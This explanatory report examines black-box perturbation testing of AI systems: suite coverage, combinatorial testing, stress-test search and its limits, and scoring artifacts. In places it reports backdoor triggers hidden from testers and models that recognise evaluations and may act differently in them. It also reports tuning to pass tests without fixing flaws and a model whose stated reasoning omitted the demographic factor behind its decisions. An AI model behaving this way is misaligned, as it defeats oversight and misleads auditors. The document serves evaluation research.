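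A tester can watch for unannounced updates to a hosted model by sending it a small, fixed set of clean and perturbed questions every week. If the results change by more than their normal variation, the tester can run the full suite. When the provider announces an update in advance, the tester should run the old and new versions on the same perturbed inputs while both are available, because once the old version is withdrawn, only its stored outputs can be used for comparison.

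## What a suite covers and what it cannot reach

Rerunning a suite can detect changes only in the behaviour it tests. A tester can measure the suite's coverage by listing kinds of input, kinds of perturbation, or combinations of these, and calculating the share of the list that the suite includes. High coverage of one list doesn't imply high coverage of the others.

### Inputs, perturbations and combinations

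Annotators define the list of input kinds. Suppose five annotators each sort customers' questions into four categories by a different attribute. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles, such as a long, difficult question about fees from a customer in Asia. A dataset of 100 questions can match at most 100 profiles, so at least 90% have no question. These profiles also omit any difference that no annotator detects. If customers have begun to mix German and English, and no annotator classifies questions by language, the suite can fill every category without containing one such question.

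Testers can measure a suite's coverage by sampling flawed inputs from the system's logs and counting how many of the flaws the suite's perturbers could have produced. The share of a perturbation library that the suite uses is a poor measure, because libraries contain changes that users never make and lack others that they do. If a quarter of the sampled flaws come from dictation software that turns "Nestlé" into "nest lay", a suite with only keyboard errors misses that quarter.

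Combinations grow fastest. IBM's library has 68 perturbations, and their order can matter, so the numbers of ordered pairs and triples are

68 × 67 = 4,556

68 × 67 × 66 = 300,696

At the price per sample in Unique's pilot, with each perturbation at one strength, running 100 questions through every pair of perturbations would cost about $8,200, and through every triple about $540,000. Testers can't ignore combinations, though, because some pairs in *Brittlebench* did far more harm than single perturbations.

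### Covering arrays

Software engineers faced the same growth in combinations with program settings. A NIST tutorial (2019) uses ten effects that can each be on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A covering array is a smaller set of tests that contains every combination of values for any t settings at least once. With t = 2 this is pairwise testing, in which at least one test covers each pair of values (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*).

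For ten on/off perturbations, labelled A to J, six tests are enough:

| Test | Perturbations switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | all ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Perturbations A and B are both on in tests 1 and 2, only A is on in test 3, only B in test 4, and neither in tests 5 and 6. Each of the 45 pairs occurs in these four combinations. The array doesn't cover order, because each test applies its perturbations in one sequence. Running test 1 again in reverse would test every pair in both orders.

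The method is based on experience with ordinary software. According to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, NIST studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one, two or at most three parameters trigger most faults. In an ordinary program, such a fault usually appears every time its triggering settings are combined, so a single test exposes it. A pair of perturbations might instead cause a language model to fail on only 3% of questions, and in test 1 the effects of the eight other perturbations would hide those failures. A question with ten changes may also have lost its meaning.

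A tester who can do more runs should therefore test the clean input, each perturbation alone and each pair of perturbations. For ten perturbations, that takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 tests, or 101 if each pair is tested in both orders, and no input has more than two perturbations.

NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* notes that any set of tests covers some proportion of the combinations, so a tester can calculate the coverage of an existing suite. But a suite can cover most pairwise combinations without ever applying two perturbations together. For example, a suite that runs the clean input and each of ten perturbations alone covers three of the four combinations for every pair (both off, only A and only B), so its pairwise coverage is 75%.

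### Predicting combinations with TestifAI

A tester can also run the simple combinations and predict the rest. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, describe a framework that does this. The user chooses perturbations, each with strengths from 0 (off) to 5. One test applies one combination of strengths to a labelled dataset, and its score is the model's accuracy. Three perturbations give 6³ = 216 tests:

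| Perturbations switched on | Number of tests | TestifAI |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | runs them |
| one | 15 | runs them |
| two | 75 | runs them |
| three | 125 | predicts them |

If perturbations acted independently, multiplying a model's accuracies under each one would predict its accuracy under all of them together. In an example from Arif and colleagues, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under single perturbations give 0.504 under all three. But this method counts the errors the model makes on clean inputs three times. For a model that is 82% accurate on clean inputs and unaffected by any of the three perturbations, it would predict 0.82³, or 55%, instead of 82%. Dividing each accuracy by the clean accuracy, then multiplying the product of these ratios by the clean accuracy, corrects this.

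TestifAI's main method trains a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on the outcomes of the 91 tests it has run. The forest then predicts the accuracy for each of the other 125 tests without assuming independence. The user can ask about a region of the space, such as "zoom above 2, or brightness at 5 with blur at 1", and TestifAI returns the average score of the tests in it.

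Predicting 125 of the 216 tests saves 58% of the calls to the model. TestifAI saves more by sending inputs in batches of 100 and ending a test once the accuracy has settled. Arif and colleagues tried it on four image models and one language model:

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Perturbations | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur | 73% |
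| Small photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7% | noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 62% |
| Objects in street scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | shift, scale, contrast | 73% |
| German traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6% | darkening, video errors, blur | 83% |
| Duplicate questions | RoBERTa | 91.2% | synonyms, typing errors, contractions | 58% |

To check the predictions, Arif and colleagues also ran all 216 tests for each model, which took about 47 hours for the duplicate questions. They give the overall error as less than 7%, and more than 90% of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy. The 90% figure includes the 91 tests on which the forest had trained. Up to 21 predictions could have been further off, and if all of those were for new tests, they would make up a sixth of the 125 new tests. Where all three perturbations had a strength of at least 3, the predicted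 average was off by up to 10.9 points.

Four perturbations give 1,296 possible tests, and 171 of these (13%) apply two or fewer of them at once. Predictions from those 171 tests were about as accurate as in the smaller experiment. Predictions from 171 tests chosen at random from the whole space were worse, so the simple combinations are the better ones to run.

The method misses problems that appear only when three perturbations are combined, because tests with one or two show no sign of them. Arif and colleagues suggest running a modest number of three-way tests when a tester suspects such a problem. They also ignore the order in which perturbations are applied. Accounting for order would raise the number of tests from 216 to 916. A region's average weights every combination equally, even those that are rare in use.

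TestifAI doesn't check whether a combination of perturbations preserves the input's meaning. Arif and colleagues used automatic scores of image realism and text similarity instead, but among the small photographs, images with the same realism score could be recognizable or unrecognizable. All five models tested are small and choose from fixed answers, so the results may not carry over to systems that write free text.

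### Searching for failures

A team that wants to repair failures can search for examples of them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method for finding the most likely path to a failure in a simulation. The method treats the simulator as a black box and explores it with Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the unperturbed situation, and each branch adds a change. The program follows a branch, scores the outcome and passes the score back to the earlier branches. In later rounds it mostly follows branches that have scored well, but still tries some that it has rarely visited.

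Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied the method to language models that drive a simulated car. The model reads a description of the traffic and chooses to merge left, merge right, accelerate, slow down or do nothing. The search can make nine changes to the prompt. It can ask for conservative or aggressive driving, remove any of four kinds of sensor data, remove the worked examples, add noise to the readings or shuffle the details. If at least one kind of sensor data has to remain, this gives

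2 × (2⁴ − 1) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 settings

The program asks the model for five decisions at each new setting. In one version, it earns a reward when a change makes the five decisions more varied, which Chakraborty and colleagues take as a sign of uncertainty. In another, it earns a reward when the decisions lead to worse driving, such as a crash. They compared a search of all the settings with two shorter searches of about 60 each. These are the shares of visited settings in which the model chose at least three different actions, when the search rewarded variety:

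| Model | All settings | 60 settings, long chains of changes | 60 settings, short chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24% | 20% | 20% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that the short searches are efficient. If 24% of all settings make Qwen uncertain, about 24% of any 60 settings picked at random would too, so by this measure the search did no better than chance.

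Search is more useful when failures are rare. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) compared search with random simulation on software that predicts an aircraft's path. Search found more failures, and they were more severe and more likely to occur.

#### Why the results are not a failure rate

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search for failures picks inputs that look likely to cause them, so a better search would produce a higher failure rate even if the system stayed the same.

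Suppose a certain combination of blur and glare occurs in one image out of 1,000, and the system fails on 40% of such images and on no others. The true failure rate is 0.04%. A search that spends 500 of its 1,000 tests on this combination will find about 200 failures, or 20%. The tester can correct this by weighting each failure:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[failure on xᵢ] · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

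Here p is the probability that an input occurs in use, and q is the probability that the tester chooses it. Each failure has a weight of p/q = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.04%.

Importance sampling requires the tester to know both how likely an input is in real use (p) and how likely the search is to choose it (q). Tree search doesn't provide a simple q, because each choice depends on earlier results, and estimating p requires a model of real use. The search may also miss whole groups of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe.

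*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren and Corso, 2020) notes that the most likely failure limits the risk in one way, because no other single failure can be more probable. This holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and it doesn't limit the total probability of failure. If that failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and there are 1,000 others equally probable, the system fails about 10% of the time.

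### Coverage inside the network

Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run. Researchers looked for an equivalent for neural networks, which consist of many small calculating units called neurons. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) describes one such measure, neuron coverage, which is the percentage of neurons that a set of tests activates. A black-box tester can't calculate it because they see only the system's outputs, not its activations.

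Black-box testers lose little by being unable to measure neuron coverage, if critics of the measure are right. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can activate close to 100% of the neurons and that failures still remain. Finer measures divide each neuron's activity into ranges, but *NPC* (2022) objects that nobody knows how these ranges relate to the network's decisions. A coarse measure can therefore miss a kind of decision, while a fine one requires a huge number of inputs. Arif and colleagues add that tests designed to raise neuron coverage don't necessarily find more errors and often look unnatural.

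### Rare triggers

Some failures may occur only in a context that random tests seldom contain. If the context has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

If a context occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs, a tester needs about 30,000 independently sampled inputs to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The rule for zero failures gives the same number. Perturbing each of 10,000 inputs in three ways also produces 30,000 tests, but it doesn't raise the chance of including the context unless a perturbation can create it.

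Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives how wrong a tester's estimate of risk must be in the worst case. The argument compares a safe system with an unsafe one under these assumptions:

- Certain inputs, called triggers, cause the unsafe system to misbehave.
- On all other inputs, the two systems behave identically.
- Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs but at least a share δ of the inputs in use.
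- The average harm per input, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by L between triggers and other inputs.

In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car on a dataset with very little snow. For a customer in a snowy region, ε is small and δ is close to 1.

#### Random tests

Suppose the tester draws m random inputs from the test data. For at least one of the two systems, the expected error of the estimated risk is at least

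(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The sample contains no trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, in which case the two systems produce the same results. Their true risks differ by at least δL, so any single estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. If each system is equally likely, the tester's estimate is off by that much at least half the time, and multiplying the two halves gives the factor of one quarter.

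If ε is 1 in 10,000, δ is 20%, L is 1 and the tester runs 1,000 tests, the error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points. With 10,000 tests it is still at least 1.8 points. The tester can reduce this error with better data but not with better statistics. A suite of perturbations helps only with triggers that somebody can name. For example, a tester who knows that customers drive in snow can add snowy scenes or use a perturber that simulates snow, which raises ε from almost nothing to whatever share the tester wants.

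#### Tests that adapt to the results

A tester who chooses each input in the light of earlier answers, as a tree search does, might hope to do better. Srivastava rules this out for one construction, which scatters the triggers among the inputs with a random mathematical function. Each new input then has the same probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the tester has learned. The expected error is at least

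(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

This limit depends on ε, not on the larger δ. With the numbers used above, it is about 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points. It is so small because the scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

Srivastava needs cryptography to make triggers common in use while hiding them from an adaptive tester. The construction uses a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever supplies the inputs during use has the key and can make every input a trigger. A tester without the key can't find a trigger in any realistic number of attempts. The result assumes that such functions exist and that the tester can't compute the function at all, since a tester who could compute it could construct a trigger directly.

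#### What follows for ordinary failures

Srivastava notes that these are worst cases and don't imply that typically trained models behave this way. The assumptions fit a backdoor (hidden behaviour that somebody plants during training) fairly well, but they don't fit trouble with typing errors. If typing errors cause a failure on 2% of questions, 1,000 pairs will contain about 20 such failures, and the limits for rare triggers are no reason to distrust that estimate. The estimate can still be wrong if the test questions differ from real ones.

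The paper also calculates how many samples a white-box tester would need when using a probe that reads the system's internal state to detect whether a trigger is active. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 90% of inputs with an active trigger and 90% of those without one, and the tester wants to estimate the true risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 samples from real use and the same number from the test data are enough.

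The comparison with black-box testing is uneven because the black-box tester in the paper has no samples from real use. If that tester had such samples and could grade the system's outputs on them, it would need only about 740 by the same type of calculation. The advantage here comes mainly from access to real inputs.

### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had already made a broader argument without the mathematics. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, and without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how it will behave on the rest. Black-box testers therefore rely on their own ideas about which inputs matter. They can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the tests can also train the system to pass them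 without fixing the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to find damaging inputs, train the model further to see if a suppressed ability returns, and examine its internal representations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. If a white-box auditor finds that the model's internal states don't encode whether a user said they were conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal states are still imperfect.

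They also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. This would also help black-box testers, who could use a developer's list of known weaknesses to come up with the next perturber.

#### Changing a concept inside the model

In January 2026, Cyberey and colleagues compared black-box and white-box tests of small open models in four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. For the white-box test, they found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to gender or race. They then shifted the activations along it in small steps, keeping the prompt neutral, and measured how much the decision changed.

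Both methods found little bias in admissions and diagnosis, but they often disagreed in credit scoring. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a model was to predict bad credit for women than for men, so negative numbers favour women.

| Model | Prompt states the gender | Prompt gives a strongly gendered name | Change inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
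| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

A tester who only swapped "male" and "female" would have found almost no bias in Llama and bias in the wrong direction in Fin-Llama3. Cyberey and colleagues added a test with names to check the white-box result, and it showed a larger bias in Llama and the opposite sign in Fin-Llama3. Changing names is also a black-box perturbation, so a black-box tester could have found this bias, but it was the white-box test that showed the male/female swap had missed something. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the last column gives the effect of one unit of internal change, not a difference between two groups of applicants.

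The evidence from the simulated trials is weaker. Shifting the activations of Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, towards "black" raised its conviction rate by 19.7 points when the researchers derived the direction from examples of dialect, and by 4.6 points when they used another dataset. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. The check with names covered only credit scoring, so no comparable test confirms the white-box figures for the trials. Changing activations may also produce internal states that no real prompt would cause, and a strong reaction to those states doesn't show how often the model would fail on real prompts.

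### Why black-box tests remain necessary

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors deeper access without leaking the model. Auditors could run their analyses through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. But they say developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. Neither a bank that rents a model nor a company like Unique can examine the model's weights, but both can run a perturbation suite on the day they receive an account.

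A black-box test also measures the system that people use. In Unique's assistant, a typing error can disrupt the document search as well as the language model. An auditor who examines only the model's activations won't see that the search returned the wrong fact sheet, or whether a filter catches a bad answer before the client sees it. The same misspelt questions can also be run on different models, whereas directions found inside one model don't transfer directly to another.

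Black-box tests suit frequent failures that ordinary changes to the input can produce, and they can estimate how often those failures occur. A clean result is weak evidence that a system has no planted backdoor or suppressed dangerous ability. A buyer who needs assurance about either should ask the developer for white-box results or an audit with deeper access.

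## Whether the scores predict behaviour in use

Suppose typing errors lower a system's accuracy by one point in a test, and its developer concludes that customers' typing errors will do little harm. The conclusion is sound only if four things are true:

- The altered inputs resemble the ones customers send.
- The scoring separates right answers from wrong ones.
- The test reproduces the conditions of use, such as the instructions and documents that surround each question.
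- The system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

If any of these assumptions is false, the score can make a system look worse or better than it is in use. For example, a test with typing errors packed more densely than in real text can make a good system look fragile, and a test prompt without the context found in real use can make a biased system look fair.

### Artificial and natural changes to images

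*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, blur, fog, compression and similar faults to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Many researchers later used it as a general measure of robustness.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether models that stay accurate under artificial changes also stay accurate under natural ones. They evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions. One natural condition was ImageNetV2, a new test set of unaltered photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Models are less accurate on it than on the original test set.

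A more accurate model tends to do better on every set of photographs, so Taori and colleagues first removed this advantage. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. They fitted a curve β that gives the acc₂ an ordinary model would reach with a given acc₁. A model's effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For example, if ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the original photographs reach 68% on the new ones, a model with the same original accuracy that reaches 70% on the new ones has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

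Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For resistance to attacks, which change pixels very slightly to cause errors, the correlation was −0.05. Both correlations use averages over many changes. A few individual changes, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors, but training models on them did not much improve robustness to the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

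The photographs in ImageNetV2 differ from the originals in ways that are hard to name, but they are not blurred or foggy. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a blur test measures robustness in general, but it did not examine whether artificial blur predicts the effect of real blur.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Both compared the models' performance on artificially corrupted scenes with their performance on real photographs taken in conditions such as fog, snow and darkness, and both found a strong correlation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* concludes that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. The first paper draws a more cautious conclusion and points to important cases where artificial corruptions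 miss real effects.

The two studies used the same collections of images, so they are not independent confirmations. They also correlated raw performance, without correcting for general accuracy as Taori and colleagues did, so some of the correlation may only reflect that good models are good at both tasks.

Losses in artificial and real conditions can be perfectly correlated but differ in size. Suppose three models lose 5, 10 and 15 points in artificial fog and 15, 30 and 45 points in real fog. The correlation is 1, and a buyer relying on the artificial test would correctly choose the first model, but would expect it to lose 5 points in real fog instead of 15.

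ImageNet-C has also become less informative as training data has changed. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that models now train on huge collections of web images that already contain blur and compression. Their scores on older benchmarks like ImageNet-C are approaching the maximum, and it is unclear whether they can handle unfamiliar changes or have just seen these ones in training. This doesn't matter for a product that receives blurry photographs, because that blur will be familiar too. But a good score on blur is now weak evidence that a model will handle a fault that is rare on the web, such as a damaged sensor.

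### Real and generated typing errors

The same question applies to typing errors in text suites. Zhao and colleagues compared their keyboard-based errors with random edits on one model, Qwen3-4B. Random edits did significantly more harm in reading comprehension and mathematics at all three strengths. The difference wasn't significant in multiple-choice knowledge questions or in judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Random edits therefore exaggerate the harm only on some tasks. The keyboard-based errors are also synthetic. Liu and colleagues used the same generator and state that their inputs are not meant to represent natural writing.

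Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*. They inserted misspellings that people had made while editing Wikipedia into mathematics questions. Across six open models, these real errors reduced accuracy by about 8%, more than generated typing errors or heavy random punctuation did. Letting a model answer up to 25 times and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy but didn't remove the gap.

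An example from the study suggests why. People have made each of the misspellings in it, but hardly anyone makes so many in one question. Part of a question about a woman who keeps ducks became "The eats three por breakfast every morning Rand bakes muffins por heir friends". About two fifths of the words in the full question had changed, some of them into other valid words. The model assumed that the ducks ate the three eggs when "She" became "The", and it failed to subtract the four eggs used in the muffins because "with four" had become "Width four". It answered $26 instead of $18.

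In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) avoided this problem by using whole edits. They replaced passages in reading tests with later versions of the same passages from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only versions that still contained the answer text. On two standard tests, older reading models lost at most about 3% of their score.

The losses were larger on harder material. GPT-4o lost 7.8% and 6.2% on two sets of questions selected because older models had failed on them. Because of that selection, these figures can't be used to estimate ordinary failure rates, but they show that newer models share some of the old weaknesses. On DROP, where a model often has to calculate with numbers from the passage, 13 models lost 22% on average. Some of that loss may be spurious, because an edit can change a number needed for the calculation while leaving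 the text of the old answer in place.

The position of an edit mattered more than its type. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of cases where the older models failed after an edit, compared with 71.5% of cases where they still answered correctly. A typing-error test can therefore underestimate the harm if it mostly changes unimportant words. Wu and colleagues also found that training older models on artificial changes made them better at handling the natural edits, so there is some overlap between the two kinds of change.

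Many customers don't type. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that in some voice interfaces, a second AI model transcribes the speech and rewrites it, so the system under test receives neither the user's words nor anything like a typing error. It also criticizes much of the earlier work for choosing edits that probe a model instead of reproducing what users do.

A tester with access to logs can use real errors instead of generated ones. They collect misspelt questions from users, have a person correct only the spelling, and run both versions. This preserves the natural form, position and frequency of the errors. Suppose that, out of 400 such questions, the system answers 12 correctly only after the correction and 4 correctly only before it. The real misspellings then lower accuracy by (12 − 4)/400, or two percentage points. If the suite's generated errors lower accuracy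 by six points at its usual setting, that setting is too harsh for estimating ordinary failures.

### Scoring that creates false sensitivity

Even with realistic inputs, a score may drop because of the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods explain much of the sensitivity to wording that other researchers have reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the instructions and the format of the answer options, such as letters or numbers, but not the questions.

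They then scored the models in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions takes the possible answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without checking the model's actual reply. This can go wrong if a template leads the model to begin its reply with a sentence instead of a letter. For the second method, they used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each reply matched the correct answer.

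Under the traditional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the models was also more stable with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. Each row uses the same models for both methods.

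| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH, competition problems | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Each of the first four rows covers only four models, so a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, but the rankings on GPQA still changed considerably. On MATH, fixed rules can work as well as a judge because the scoring program recognizes different ways of writing the same mathematical expression.

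Hua and colleagues also had people grade replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of questions, the grade was the same under all 12, which they present as evidence that templates hardly matter. The models answered the other 27% correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, and on GPQA this share was 48%. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

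Both readings are compatible. If each template had a 2.6% chance of changing a question's usual grade, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − 0.026)¹² ≈ 0.27

Even if each wording has only a small chance of changing a question's grade, more than a quarter of questions can change grade at least once, while gains and losses largely cancel out in the average.

Kostić and colleagues scored the same answers to SQuAD in three ways. On average across the 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered the share of exact matches by 4.2 points, word overlap by 3.4 points and a score for similarity of meaning by 1.8 points.

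The loss is smaller with more tolerant metrics, as Hua and colleagues would predict, but some remains under all three metrics. The similarity score may also be so tolerant that it misses real errors.

The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* left the questions unchanged, so the study provides little evidence about typing errors, which still lowered commercial models' scores by several points in *Brittlebench*. A tester who finds a large drop should rescore the stored outputs with a second metric before attributing the drop to the system. If the drop disappears and people agree with the second metric, the first metric caused it.

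### Hiring tests with realistic context

A test with real inputs and sound scoring can still leave out the conditions that cause a failure. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this with an invariance test. They gave models real IT résumés, changed only the signals of the candidate's race or gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

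In the simple version of the test, the instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and White candidates were almost the same. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer's prompt might. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

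The effect depended on combinations of details. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the study, the gaps always favoured Black and female candidates. The gap stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks removed an obvious possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description.

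For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Only comparing the models' paired outputs revealed the bias. This is a strong argument for perturbation tests, provided they run in the right context.

A test can also miss bias when the model rejects nearly every candidate. Claude 4 Sonnet did this under the top-10% instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. A model that rejects all candidates has identical interview rates for every group, even if it would favour some groups under a less strict instruction. Testers should therefore report the overall acceptance rate alongside the gap in interview rates between groups.

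Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their setting is still simplified. For example, most of their prompts had no detailed job description. They reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points by editing the models' internal activations, which requires access to the weights. A black-box tester can't make those edits but can test their effect with the same paired résumés.

The tester should run each scenario inside the product's actual prompt and vary the surrounding details too. Three company descriptions, two answer formats and two levels of selectivity give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts, and each requires a new set of calls. If that is too many, the tester should start with the contexts that customers use most.

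### Models that recognize tests

A language model may also respond differently because the input looks like a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can recognize a test could behave differently in one, but the ability doesn't prove that it does.

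Whether a model recognises a test probably matters little when the test measures whether typing errors spoil a calculation. It matters more for behaviour that developers specifically train, such as refusing dangerous requests or treating applicants equally. If a model is unusually careful throughout a test, it will answer both the clean and the altered inputs carefully, and the measured difference will be close to zero. In the hiring study, the added context may have caused the bias, or the bare prompts may have looked like a familiar fairness test.

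A tester can reduce the risk that the system recognises the test by replaying real requests from the logs, with the original instructions and earlier messages, and changing only one detail. They can also compare the system's general behaviour in testing and in use. If it refuses 4% of requests in use but 9% of similar requests in the test, the test is not reproducing normal behaviour, although the cause may be something other than recognition.

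### Who sets the passing score

People, not the testing software, set the passing score. According to CORDIS, QuantPi also leaves people to decide whether to deploy, delay or withdraw a system. Engineers and board members need different amounts of detail, but QuantPi wants every summary to be traceable to specific test results.

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a number either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or assessing people's creditworthiness, to be appropriately accurate and robust. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. Article 9 requires developers to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. Many of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European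 Commission proposed postponing them, so developers need to check which date applies to their system.

Harmonised standards are meant to turn such general duties into technical requirements. A developer who follows a standard can presume that the system meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. In the CORDIS article, QuantPi's Lukas Bieringer describes these standards as "missing to date" and says that companies struggle to produce technical evidence that satisfies auditors. QuantPi sells software for producing that evidence, so it has an interest in emphasizing these problems.

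International guidance covers test methods more than acceptable limits. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) includes metamorphic testing as one way to test AI systems, and ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Both are technical reports, so they impose no requirements. Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), organizations should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment and document how far the results generalize, but they decide what level of risk is acceptable.

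A company therefore has to work out its own limit from the harm it is willing to accept. Take a bank whose assistant receives 2,500 questions in a working week, 15% of them with typing errors. That makes 375 misspelt questions. If the bank accepts one wrong answer a week because of typing errors, the limit is

1 / 375 ≈ 0.27%

By the rule for zero failures, the tester would need about 1,125 independent pairs without a failure to show that the rate is below this limit. If advisers catch 80% of wrong answers before a client sees them, the assistant could make five such errors a week for each one that reaches a client. The limit would rise to 1.3%, and 225 pairs without a failure would be enough. The assumption about the advisers changes the requirement fivefold, so it needs evidence as much as the failure rate does. The bank could plant known errors and count how many the advisers notice.

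The bank should set the limit before seeing the results and compare it with the upper end of the confidence interval. If the measured rate is 1% but the interval extends to 2.5%, the test has not shown that the rate is below 1.3%.

### What a report has to state

Published results rarely contain enough information for a reader to check these points. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects published results in a common format and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing. Developers may have published some of the missing settings in places the system doesn't search.

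Independent confirmation was also rare, as 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

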